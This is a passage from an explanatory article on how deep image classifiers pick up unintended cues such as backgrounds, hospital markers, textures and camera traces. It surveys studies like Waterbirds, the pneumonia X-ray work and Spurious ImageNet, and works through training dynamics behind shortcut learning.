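# Unintended features in deep classifiers, and how to train classifiers not to learn them

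## Intended features, unintended cues and what it means to learn one

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, an X-ray or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes. A deep classifier does this with a neural network of many layers. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets its decision rule by adjusting the network's parameters, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels on a collection of examples. The resulting rule fits the examples but may not be the one the designer intended. A network meant to detect pneumonia may partly be detecting which hospital took the X-ray, and a network meant to tell birds apart may rely on the water behind them. Such classifiers can do very well on the usual tests and then fail when the hospitals or backgrounds change.

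### How a deep classifier turns an input into a label

Each layer before the last multiplies its input vector (a list of numbers) by a matrix of parameters, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. The vectors passed between layers are representations of the input, and "the representation" usually means the vector h that reaches the last layer. The last layer is linear. It computes a score wₖ · h + bₖ for each class k, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. So the earlier layers compute features and the last layer weights them. A feature can be present in h but barely affect the prediction if the last layer gives it little weight.

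Ordinary training, which the technical literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss over the n training examples:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the network, xᵢ an input, yᵢ its label, and ℓ the loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The algorithm takes a small batch of examples, computes how the loss would change with each parameter, shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The starting values may be random or come from a network already trained on a larger dataset.

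The formula contains inputs and labels, but no rule for getting from one to the other. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy task, telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. At least three rules fit these images: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). A small network trained on them learned to use location. It did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved to other corners.

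### Features, cues and groups

The standard example in this field is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird images. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95 percent of the waterbirds are on water and 95 percent of the landbirds are on land.

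The *intended feature* is the property of the input that the classifier is meant to use, here the bird. An *unintended cue*, or just *cue*, is any other property that helps to predict the label in the training data, here the background. Which is which depends on the designer's purpose and can't be determined from the pixels alone. As the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out, if the designer wanted to classify habitats, the background would be the intended feature and the bird would be the cue. A *spurious correlation* is a link between cue and label that holds in the training data but that we don't expect to hold in use.

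A *group* is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the cue. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background give four groups. The waterbirds on land and the landbirds on water are the *conflicting examples*, because the cue points to the wrong label. They are rare, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A *group label* is an annotation of an image's background, and *worst-group accuracy* is the classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

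### Why ordinary test accuracy hides the fault

On a simplified version of the bird data, a classifier that uses only the background predicts "waterbird" whenever the background is water and "landbird" whenever it is land.

| Group | Share of training data | Share of a balanced test | Accuracy of the background-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 49% | 25% | 100% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 25% | 0% |
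| Landbird on water | 1% | 25% | 0% |
| Landbird on land | 49% | 25% | 100% |

Accuracy on a test set is the average of the accuracies on each group, weighted by the group's share of the set. Developers usually hold out a random part of their data as a test set, so the groups have the same shares in it as in the training set. On such a test set, the background-only classifier scores 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98, or 98 percent. It scores 0 percent on the conflicting examples alone and 50 percent on the balanced test, the same as random guessing.

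A classifier that uses only the bird and gets 3 percent of the images wrong in every group scores 97 percent on all of these tests. A developer who chooses between the two by ordinary test accuracy will therefore choose the other classifier, which scores 98 percent without using the bird. A larger test set of the same kind would only measure the 98 percent more precisely. The validation set, the held-out data on which developers compare settings, can have the same problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) notes that validation and test splits often contain the same spurious correlation as the training data, so the high score persists through both model selection and final evaluation.

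If a fraction c of the images in use are conflicting, the background-only classifier has accuracy 1 − c, which is 98 percent at c = 0.02, 80 percent at c = 0.2 and zero at c = 1. The bird-only classifier stays at 97 percent throughout. Robustness here means staying accurate when the mix of groups changes. Worst-group accuracy is of interest because accuracy on any mixture of the four groups is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them. Sagawa and colleagues use the same fact about losses, that the worst expected loss over all mixtures equals the loss on the worst group. The guarantee covers only new mixtures of known groups, so it does not apply to an image from outside them, such as a bird in a living room.

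Real classifiers tend to use the bird and the background together, so the numbers are less stark. With ordinary training on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues measured 97.3 percent average test accuracy and 60.0 percent on the worst group, even though the network had fitted every training image, including the conflicting ones. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that ordinary training reaches 98.1 percent with the groups weighted as in the training set, 88.1 percent with the four groups weighted equally, and 70.7 percent on the worst group. All three figures describe the same training method on the same dataset, so readers have to check how any "average accuracy" in this literature is weighted. The 97.3 percent is the higher kind of average because Sagawa and colleagues weight the group results by the skewed training proportions, even though the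 Waterbirds test set splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water.

### Decodable, relied on, harmful

"The classifier has learned the background" can mean that the background is decodable from the representation, that the classifier relies on it, or that this reliance does harm. People often conflate these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

A feature is *decodable* if a *probe* can read it from the representation. A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one such as logistic regression, that takes h as input. To test whether the background is decodable, we freeze the network, compute h for many images with known backgrounds, train the probe to predict the background from h, and test it on new images. The probe's score is meaningful only when compared with the score from guessing, and preferably also with the score of a probe on a control network with nothing in its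 training to favor keeping the feature.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built such controls in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Yet probes on these networks distinguished past from present with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50, and did about as well on networks trained with mixed tenses. Much of the tense information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors, because probe accuracy dropped to little more than 60 percent when those vectors started from random values. Detecting a cue with a probe therefore doesn't show that the classifier uses it.

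A classifier can also rely on something else when the intended feature is decodable from its representation. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. The label followed the bottom half, but in one version of the data the top half also matched the label in every training image. Networks trained on that version scored 0 percent on the worst group. Logistic regression on their representations could still identify the bottom half with high accuracy in two of the three datasets, but was less accurate in the third, where the bottom half showed cars and trucks. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that, over a range of problems, ordinary training represents the intended feature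 about as well as a method designed to protect the worst group, and that most of that method's advantage comes from how the last layer weighs the features.

*Reliance* is the degree to which changing the cue alone changes the output, so evidence of it has to come from an intervention. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied an older, non-deep image classifier whose training data had a source tag on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture markedly lowered the score for "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". A deep network that they fine-tuned on the same data barely reacted to the loss of the tag. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) intervenes inside the network, by removing a property from the representation and measuring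 how performance on the main task changes.

Low accuracy on conflicting examples is weaker evidence of reliance than it looks, because a network can score poorly on them even when its training data lack the suspected correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds and found 73.8 percent worst-group accuracy, which rose to 93.7 percent when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. This intervention shows that the backgrounds were lowering accuracy. But they also trained a network only on birds against grey, so that background and label were not correlated in those training images, and it still reached just 75.2 percent on the worst group of the ordinary test images. Presumably unfamiliar backgrounds disrupt such a network's predictions, or its pretraining had already linked some birds to some places.

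Showing *harm* requires either test data from the setting where the classifier will be used, or group accuracies and an estimate of how common each group will be there. It also requires an account of the consequences of errors. Reliance on water is nearly harmless where 98 percent of the birds are in their usual place and mistakes have no consequences. Similar reliance on an unintended cue is more serious if the other 2 percent are patients, because all the errors fall on them.

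### What "spurious" means

In statistics, a correlation between two quantities is spurious if neither causes the other. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the word differently. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and found that only 4 percent explained the word in causal terms. The most common criterion was whether the correlation generalises to new data (44 percent), followed by relevance to the task (36 percent), social or ethical harm (28 percent) and whether a human would use it (18 percent). Some papers could be counted under more than one criterion. For training, these criteria reduce to three meanings: not causal, not stable across settings, and not wanted by the designer.

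A correlation can be stable even if it is not causal or not wanted. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, since both depend on the phase of the moon, but the link is stable and would be good enough for prediction. They also give an example of a stable but unwanted correlation, from the moderation of online comments. Minority groups are frequent targets of abuse, and a classifier that relies on this penalises innocent mentions of them. Similarly, waterbirds do appear on water more often than landbirds, so a designer who rejects the background as a cue is rejecting a real regularity, which more photographs from nature would not remove.

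Of these, a training method can act directly on instability, provided the data show it. If the link between background and label is weaker or reversed in some groups, or differs between hospitals, a method can favour rules that hold across all of them. It cannot act directly on causality, because a fixed set of examples does not reveal what would happen if the background changed and the bird stayed the same, unless one adds assumptions or makes the changed images. The designer's wishes are not in the data either, but a method can use them once somebody names the cue and supplies group labels, edited images or examples from another setting. Bell and Wang caution, I think rightly, that anyone claiming robustness must specify the settings it applies to, because no correlation holds in every conceivable setting.

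Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label and occurs with more than one label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that a cue can be spurious and still match the label perfectly. The objection is sound, and such a cue is the worst case for training because there are no conflicting examples from which a method could learn that the cue is unreliable.

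### Names for the problem

The oldest of the current names, the *Clever Hans effect*, comes from a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany around 1900. Hans was responding to involuntary signals from his questioners. These gave him the right answer in about 90 percent of cases, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), but he failed when he could not see the questioner's face. Psychologists adopted the term for success through unintended cues, and Lapuschkin and colleagues applied it to machine learning with their "Clever Hans predictors". *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) still uses the horse to introduce the subject.

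Geirhos and colleagues use the term *shortcut learning* to group failures that researchers had previously treated separately. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from it. They compare this to what comparative psychologists call "unintended cue learning" in animals. In one case, rats seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls but were using the smell of the paint.

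Researchers who start from groups and try to raise worst-group accuracy use the name *group robustness*. *Simplicity bias* is a proposed cause, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns rather than complex ones that predict the label equally well. Delzer and Bender complain that these communities mostly cite their own members despite working on the same problem, so a search for remedies needs to cover all four names.

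## Evidence that trained classifiers use unintended cues

### Chest X-rays and the hospital that took them

Hospitals differ in how many of their patients have pneumonia, and also in their scanners, file formats and the markers technicians place in the frame. A classifier that can tell where an X-ray came from can therefore use that information to help predict pneumonia. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems to test whether deep classifiers do this. Pneumonia was marked on 34.2 percent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2 percent from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 percent from Indiana.

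Their measure was the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive image above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together reached 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would score 0.861 without any medical knowledge, because Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 positive images and NIH about 80 percent of the negative ones. This rule can't separate positive from negative images within a single hospital, where the network scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH).

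Differences in patients and labelling weaken the evidence from the drop in Indiana. Indiana's patients were all outpatients, and Mount Sinai labelled more liberally, counting an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The pooled network also did better in Indiana than networks trained on NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756). So these results show that the internal score was inflated, but not that pooling the hospitals made the classifier worse elsewhere.

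In a second experiment, Zech and colleagues isolated the cue by varying only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5 percent of each set.

| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from the two hospitals | AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
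| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the network scored on images from the hospitals it was trained on. Its scores on images from Indiana were lower in all four unbalanced versions than in the balanced one. Since the hospitals and their labelling rules were the same in every version, this is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue. The size of the drop is uncertain, because Indiana had only 39 positive images and the confidence intervals for its scores overlap.

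Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was right on 99.95 percent of the NIH images and 99.98 percent of the Mount Sinai images. The cue is therefore available in the pixels, though this doesn't show that a pneumonia detector uses it. The cue would also be hard to crop out. The network picked up the metal tokens that mark left and right, but when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty. Training at a single hospital does not necessarily avoid the problem. Another network distinguished images taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without an error, and the two departments had different scanners and different rates of pneumonia.

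### COVID-19 detectors

In the first year of the pandemic, many developers took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so any feature that distinguished the collections predicted the label perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) rebuilt such a dataset. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the negative images came from the NIH. A standard network trained on these data did well on new images from the same collections but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

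The researchers expected a network trained on the Valencian data to generalize better, because its positive and negative images came from the same region. But it also did well on its own test images and poorly on the other dataset. Simpler models had the same gap. The gap also remained when an X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, which makes it less likely that the gap came from patients whose lungs looked normal.

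DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, leaving the lungs unchanged. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four of these had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the frame, where they tended to be in the positive collection, raised the odds about 700-fold. Like pasting a source tag onto a photograph of a car, these edits provide direct evidence that the network relied on the cues being edited, here the markers and the shoulder position. The figures are for individual images, so they don't give the average effect.

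Testing in a new hospital would not catch every such cue. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) in images from hospitals they had not been trained on. If either is correlated with the disease at both the training and test hospitals, a classifier can use it and pass the external test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance. They inferred this from the size of the gap and the existence of cues that also work at other hospitals, rather than measuring the share directly.

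The way a dataset is assembled seems to strongly affect whether unintended cues predict the label. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes detectors that each look for one kind of cue, such as image sharpness. The detectors showed that sharpness and contrast both predicted the label in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason why a systematic review one year into the pandemic found so few clinically viable models, but it states this as background and does not test it.

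### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and its most common version has 1,000 classes. Unlike Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues built to contain a cue, ImageNet had no cue added on purpose. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 classes for cues that are enough on their own to make a classifier predict the class.

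Neuhaus and colleagues started their search from the last layer. For the training images of each class k, they multiplied each entry of h by its weight in wₖ and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these products varied most. Each direction contributes separately to the class score. They then started from a plain grey image and changed its pixels to increase one contribution at a time. For one of the "hummingbird" directions, the resulting image showed a bird feeder and no bird. About 15 percent of the hummingbird training images show such a feeder.

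The procedure works only on a network trained to withstand small deliberate changes to the pixels, because on an ordinary network it produces meaningless noise. A person inspected ten directions per class, which took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet, and a second person checked the findings. They agreed on 322 cues in 233 classes.

The main evidence comes from ordinary photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues searched nine million web images for ones that contained a cue for a class but no object of that class. Four ImageNet classifiers, three of which had not been used to find the cues, labelled feeders without birds as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. They answered "hummingbird" even when there were bees in some of the feeder pictures, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Because the photographs are unedited and don't contain the object, neither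 artefacts of cutting and pasting nor the object itself can explain the predictions.

For their test set, Spurious ImageNet, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 images for each of 100 cues, including an image only if at least two of the four classifiers had already misclassified it. The set therefore shows that these errors occur and can be used to compare classifiers, but it can't be used to estimate how often the errors occur in use, such as the share of feeder photographs that would be misclassified.

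The comparison again uses an AUC, here the probability that a real test image of the class gets a higher score for that class than a cue-only image. A classifier that ignored the cues would score close to 1. ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, averaged 0.803 when trained on the 1,000 classes alone and 0.910 when first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. The improvement may be partly because "bird feeder" has its own class in the larger version. A much larger model, pretrained on other data and 89.8 percent accurate on ImageNet, reached 0.919. More data and better models reduced the problem but did not remove it. Large vision-language models still make such errors on SpuriVerse, a newer benchmark.

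Neuhaus and colleagues also subtracted the positive contribution of the marked directions from the class scores, leaving everything else unchanged. In the network used for the search, the average AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 57.4 to 56.8 percent. So these directions contributed to the false predictions, but they weren't the only cause, because the AUC was still below 1.

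### Texture or shape

An unintended cue can be a property of the object itself, such as its surface texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. They used style transfer to make images in which the two conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96 percent matched the shape for people, compared with about 22 percent for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network.

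They also trained the same network on a version of ImageNet in which every image had the texture of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The share of shape answers rose to about 81 percent. The preference therefore depended on the training data and wasn't a fixed property of the architecture.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Not Biased Towards Texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes a conclusion drawn from tests that force a network to choose between two conflicting cues. Such tests show which cue the network follows, but not how much it relies on either in normal images. Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed shape, texture or colour separately and measured how much performance fell. By this measure, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet relied mainly on local shape (the form of small parts), and newer architectures and training methods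 reduced that reliance. Models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

Both results can be true because the experiments tested different things. A cat with elephant skin is an unusual input, and a network may classify it by its skin even though removing texture from an ordinary photograph reduces the network's accuracy only a little. But the 2019 result no longer supports the common claim that such networks recognise objects mainly by texture. It still supports two narrower claims, that the networks don't use the overall outline as people do and that changing the training images can change how much they rely on each cue.

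### Traces of the camera

Many classifiers now start from a pretrained vision encoder, a network that turns images into representations for use in other tasks. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 encoders for information about how an image was taken and processed. The researchers trained linear probes on the encoders' representations to predict, for instance, which of six levels of JPEG compression an image had undergone. With encoders trained to match images with captions, such as CLIP, the probes could exceed 80 percent accuracy, compared with 17 percent for guessing. Probes could also identify the camera's manufacturer two to three times as often as guessing would, even after the researchers had masked 95 percent of each image to hide what it showed.

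This shows that the traces can be decoded. To test whether they affect anything else, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find its partner among other images by similarity. One encoder was nearly perfect when the other images came from a different type of camera than the query, but fell below 85 percent when they came from the same type. By the encoder's measure of similarity, a photograph of a different object taken with the same type of camera could be closer to the query than a photograph of the same object taken with the other type.

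Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, looked for the cause. They suspected that cameras and processing are correlated with subject matter in the training data. In a large set of web images, for example, football photographs tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. To test this, they assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings. They recompressed a chosen percentage of each class's images with its assigned setting and the rest with a random one, then trained a new network on each version of the dataset.

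When the compression setting was not linked to class, a probe could barely predict it from the representation. As the link grew stronger, probe accuracy rose, and so did a measure of reliance on compression. To measure reliance, Stojnić and colleagues classified each test image by the labels of its nearest neighbours in the representation, once with only images of the correct class sharing its compression and once with only images of the wrong classes sharing it. The pictured objects were the same both times, so any difference in accuracy came from the compression. Strong links also lowered accuracy on the original test images and raised it on test images that had the same artificial link.

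*Invisible Shortcuts* therefore shows both decodability and reliance, using separate tests. The evidence for reliance concerns similarity between representations, and a trained last layer might give the traces less weight. The two situations compared are also extremes that would rarely occur in full. Without an artificial link, the effect is modest. For a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet, a probe identified the compression level with 37.3 percent accuracy, but the two situations differed by only 2.7 percentage points for compression and 4.2 points for resizing.

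A less controlled experiment on web images gave similar results. Stojnić and colleagues trained image-and-caption models on three sets of 6.4 million images, in which the link between camera settings and topic was weaker than, equal to or stronger than the natural one. Models trained on the set with the strongest link consistently showed the most interference from the camera type. The probe results were inconclusive, so a developer using only probes would have missed the effect.

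### Patterns too small to see

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change, usually invisible to people, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that many such changes use real regularities in the data, whereas researchers had long treated them as exploiting a flaw in the network. They call a feature *non-robust* if it helps predict the label on normal images but a tiny pixel change can reverse what it indicates.

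To test the idea, they built a training set that looks wrong to a person:

1. Train an ordinary classifier f on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.
2. For each training image x, pick a target class t at random.
3. Find an altered image x′ that minimises ℓ(f(x′), t) while staying within a small distance ε of x, so that f now answers t.
4. Store x′ with the label t.

In the new set, an image that clearly shows a dog may be labelled "cat". Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network only on this set and tested it on normal, correctly labelled images. It classified 63.3 percent of them correctly, compared with 95.3 percent after ordinary training and 10 percent for guessing.

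Because the label t was chosen at random, the visible animal is almost useless for predicting it. The images labeled "cat" all contain the faint pattern that the first classifier treats as evidence for a cat, and the new network learns that pattern. Normal photographs of cats also contain it, so the network classifies many of them correctly.

A second version of the experiment gives stronger evidence. The target is always the next class in a fixed order, so every dog gets the label "frog". The visible animal now predicts the label perfectly, but a network that learned only this rule would get every normal test image wrong. The fresh network still scored 43.7 percent on those images, so it must also have learned the faint patterns, and they often outweighed the visible animal.

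The journal *Distill* published several replies in the same year. Gabriel Goh found that some robust features leak into the set with random targets, which accounts for part of the 63.3 percent, but he found little sign of this in the fixed-order set. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool a classifier, but a new network trained on them learns nothing useful about normal images. At least some adversarial examples therefore exploit flaws in the classifier rather than useful features. Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn something useful from unaltered images labelled with another model's wrong answers. He suggested that the relabelled set indirectly passes on what the first classifier had learned, though this does not identify what that information is.

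In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later questioned how general these patterns are. They found that non-robust features are useful for networks trained with labels but much less useful for networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in masked parts of an image. The patterns' usefulness may therefore depend partly on the training method, not only on the photographs. Still, a network can reach useful accuracy with cues that no person would notice in the images, so inspecting the training data by eye is not enough to rule them out.

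### The tank detector

The best-known example of a classifier using an unintended cue may never have happened. In the usual version, an army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network classified held-out photographs perfectly but failed in the field, because the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days. In other versions, the weather is reversed or the cue is the time of day.

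Gwern Branwen collected these versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no report of the failed project, no data and no agreement on who ran it. In the early 1960s, researchers did work on detecting tanks in aerial photographs. The story most likely began with a comment by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled hearing a talk on such a system at about that time. After the talk, he suggested from the audience that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not describe any test of this idea.

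## Why training favours some cues over the intended feature

Training often settles on a cue that is sometimes wrong, even when the intended feature is right on every training example and can bring the loss closer to zero. Part of the reason is that gradient descent learns features at different speeds, which can be shown in a logistic model with only two inputs.

### A model with two inputs

Let the label y be +1 or −1. The model has two inputs. The intended feature, x₁, has size 1 and always has the same sign as the label. The cue, x₂, has size 3 and has the same sign as the label in 95 percent of the examples. The model computes the score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts +1 if the score is positive. Its loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−ys)), where ys is the margin. The margin is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the model's confidence.

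Each step of gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the average, over the training examples, of

error × y × input, where error = 1 / (1 + e^(ys)).

The error is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. When both weights are zero, it is 0.5 for every example. Gradient descent then increases w₁ at a rate of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and w₂ at a rate of 0.5 × 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.35. The score multiplies each weight by its input, so the intended feature's contribution to the score grows at a rate of 0.5 and the cue's at 3 × 1.35 = 4.05. The cue's contribution grows about 8 times faster, even though the cue is less reliable, because its larger size increases both the gradient and the weight's effect on the score.

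After ten steps with a step size of 0.1, the cue contributes about 1.8 to the score and the intended feature about 0.3. The model classifies every example correctly where the two agree and misclassifies every example where they conflict.

As training goes on, the errors on the agreeing examples shrink while those on the conflicting examples stay large. The cue's contribution peaks at about 2.4, where the upward pull from the agreeing 95 percent equals the downward pull from the conflicting 5 percent. It then falls, while all the examples continue to raise w₁. A linear model can get the conflicting examples right only by making the intended feature outweigh the cue, and this model needs more than 200 steps to do so. If training never stops, the cue's contribution settles near 1.5 and the intended feature's grows without limit, so the cue's share of the score tends to zero.

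This correction needs both time and examples in which the cue disagrees with the label. If the cue matched the label in every training example, its contribution would stay nine times as large as the intended feature's, no matter how long training lasted.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reaches a similar result for networks with several cues at once. At the start of training, the growth of each feature's contribution depends on the dataset's statistics and the strength of each feature. The derivation assumes that separate parts of the network handle the intended feature and each cue, which may not be true of real networks.

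### Networks that can memorise the exceptions

A large network can fit the examples that conflict with the cue and still use the cue. Every photograph has unique details, and a network with enough parameters can associate them with the correct label.

We can add this to the model by giving each of 1,000 training examples, 50 of them conflicting, a private input that is zero for all the others. Many settings of the weights now fit all 1,000 examples. Gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the setting that gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest sum of squared weights. If the private inputs have size 20, then on training examples where the cue and the intended feature agree, the cue contributes 0.55 to the margin, the intended feature contributes 0.36, and the private input supplies the rest. A new conflicting example has a private input to which training gave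 no weight, so its margin is 0.36 − 0.55 = −0.19. The model gets it wrong, even though it classifies every training example correctly. With private inputs of size 10, memorising takes larger weights. The cue then contributes 0.30 and the intended feature 0.67, so the model gets new conflicting examples right.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, measured the effect in image classifiers. Overparameterisation means making a model larger than it needs to be to fit every training example. They used Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair, the cue is gender, and blond men are the smallest group. They weighted the training examples so that each group counted equally.

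On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6 percent, while networks large enough to fit all the training images exceeded 60 percent. On Waterbirds, the best small model had 26.6 percent and the best large model 42.4 percent. Average error improved with size on both datasets. Without the weighting, however, worst-group error was high at every size, so small models aren't safe in themselves. The larger models lost most of the benefit of weighting.

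Sagawa and colleagues explain this by arguing that training favours classifiers that memorise as few examples as possible. In their theoretical model, the intended feature is noisy rather than small. A classifier that uses it must memorise a fixed fraction of all the examples, whereas one that uses the cleaner cue need only memorise those in which the cue conflicts with the label. They prove that, if at most one example in 2,001 conflicts and the cue is clean enough, a sufficiently large model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. A model without the private inputs that allow it to memorise individual examples can stay below one quarter under similar conditions. In their simulations, however, larger models did better on the worst group when all the groups were equally large, so the damage depends on the data as well as on model size.

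### Gradient starvation

In the two-input model, the cue also slows the learning of the intended feature. By the time the cue's contribution peaks, the growth rate of the intended feature has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.09. The model already classifies most examples correctly, so those examples add little to the gradient. Half of the remaining gradient on w₁ comes from the 5 percent of examples in which the cue conflicts with the intended feature.

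*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation* and described how common features slow the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended it to features of different strength. In their simplest example, the points of two classes form interlocking crescents. When no straight line can separate the classes, a small network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a line could just separate them, the network learned an almost straight boundary very close to the points and ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

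Their definition concerns the end of training. Let zⱼ be the trained network's response to feature j, and sᵢ the strength of feature i. Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ / d(sᵢ²) < 0.

Strengthening feature i lowers the final response to feature j, even though j itself has not changed. Pezeshki and colleagues prove this for two interacting features of unequal strength. Their proof approximates the network as a linear function of its parameters, which suits very wide networks.

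If starvation happens because the errors vanish, penalising large scores should let the weaker feature develop by keeping the model from becoming too confident. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the label in training, with the correlation reversed in the test. Ordinary training reached 24 percent accuracy on the test, and adding the penalty raised this to 68 percent. A classifier that uses only shape can reach about 75 percent, because some of the labels are randomly wrong.

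The penalised network had still learned the colour. Given colour alone, it was wrong as often as the ordinary network, but it was less confident, so the shape could outweigh the colour when both were present. This result fits the proposed mechanism well, but it isn't an estimate of what the penalty would achieve in practice, because the researchers chose the settings by looking at test results.

### Simple features

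*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures the simplicity of an input by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that input alone. If the positive examples lie to the right of zero and the negative ones to the left, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands along the axis, the boundary needs four.

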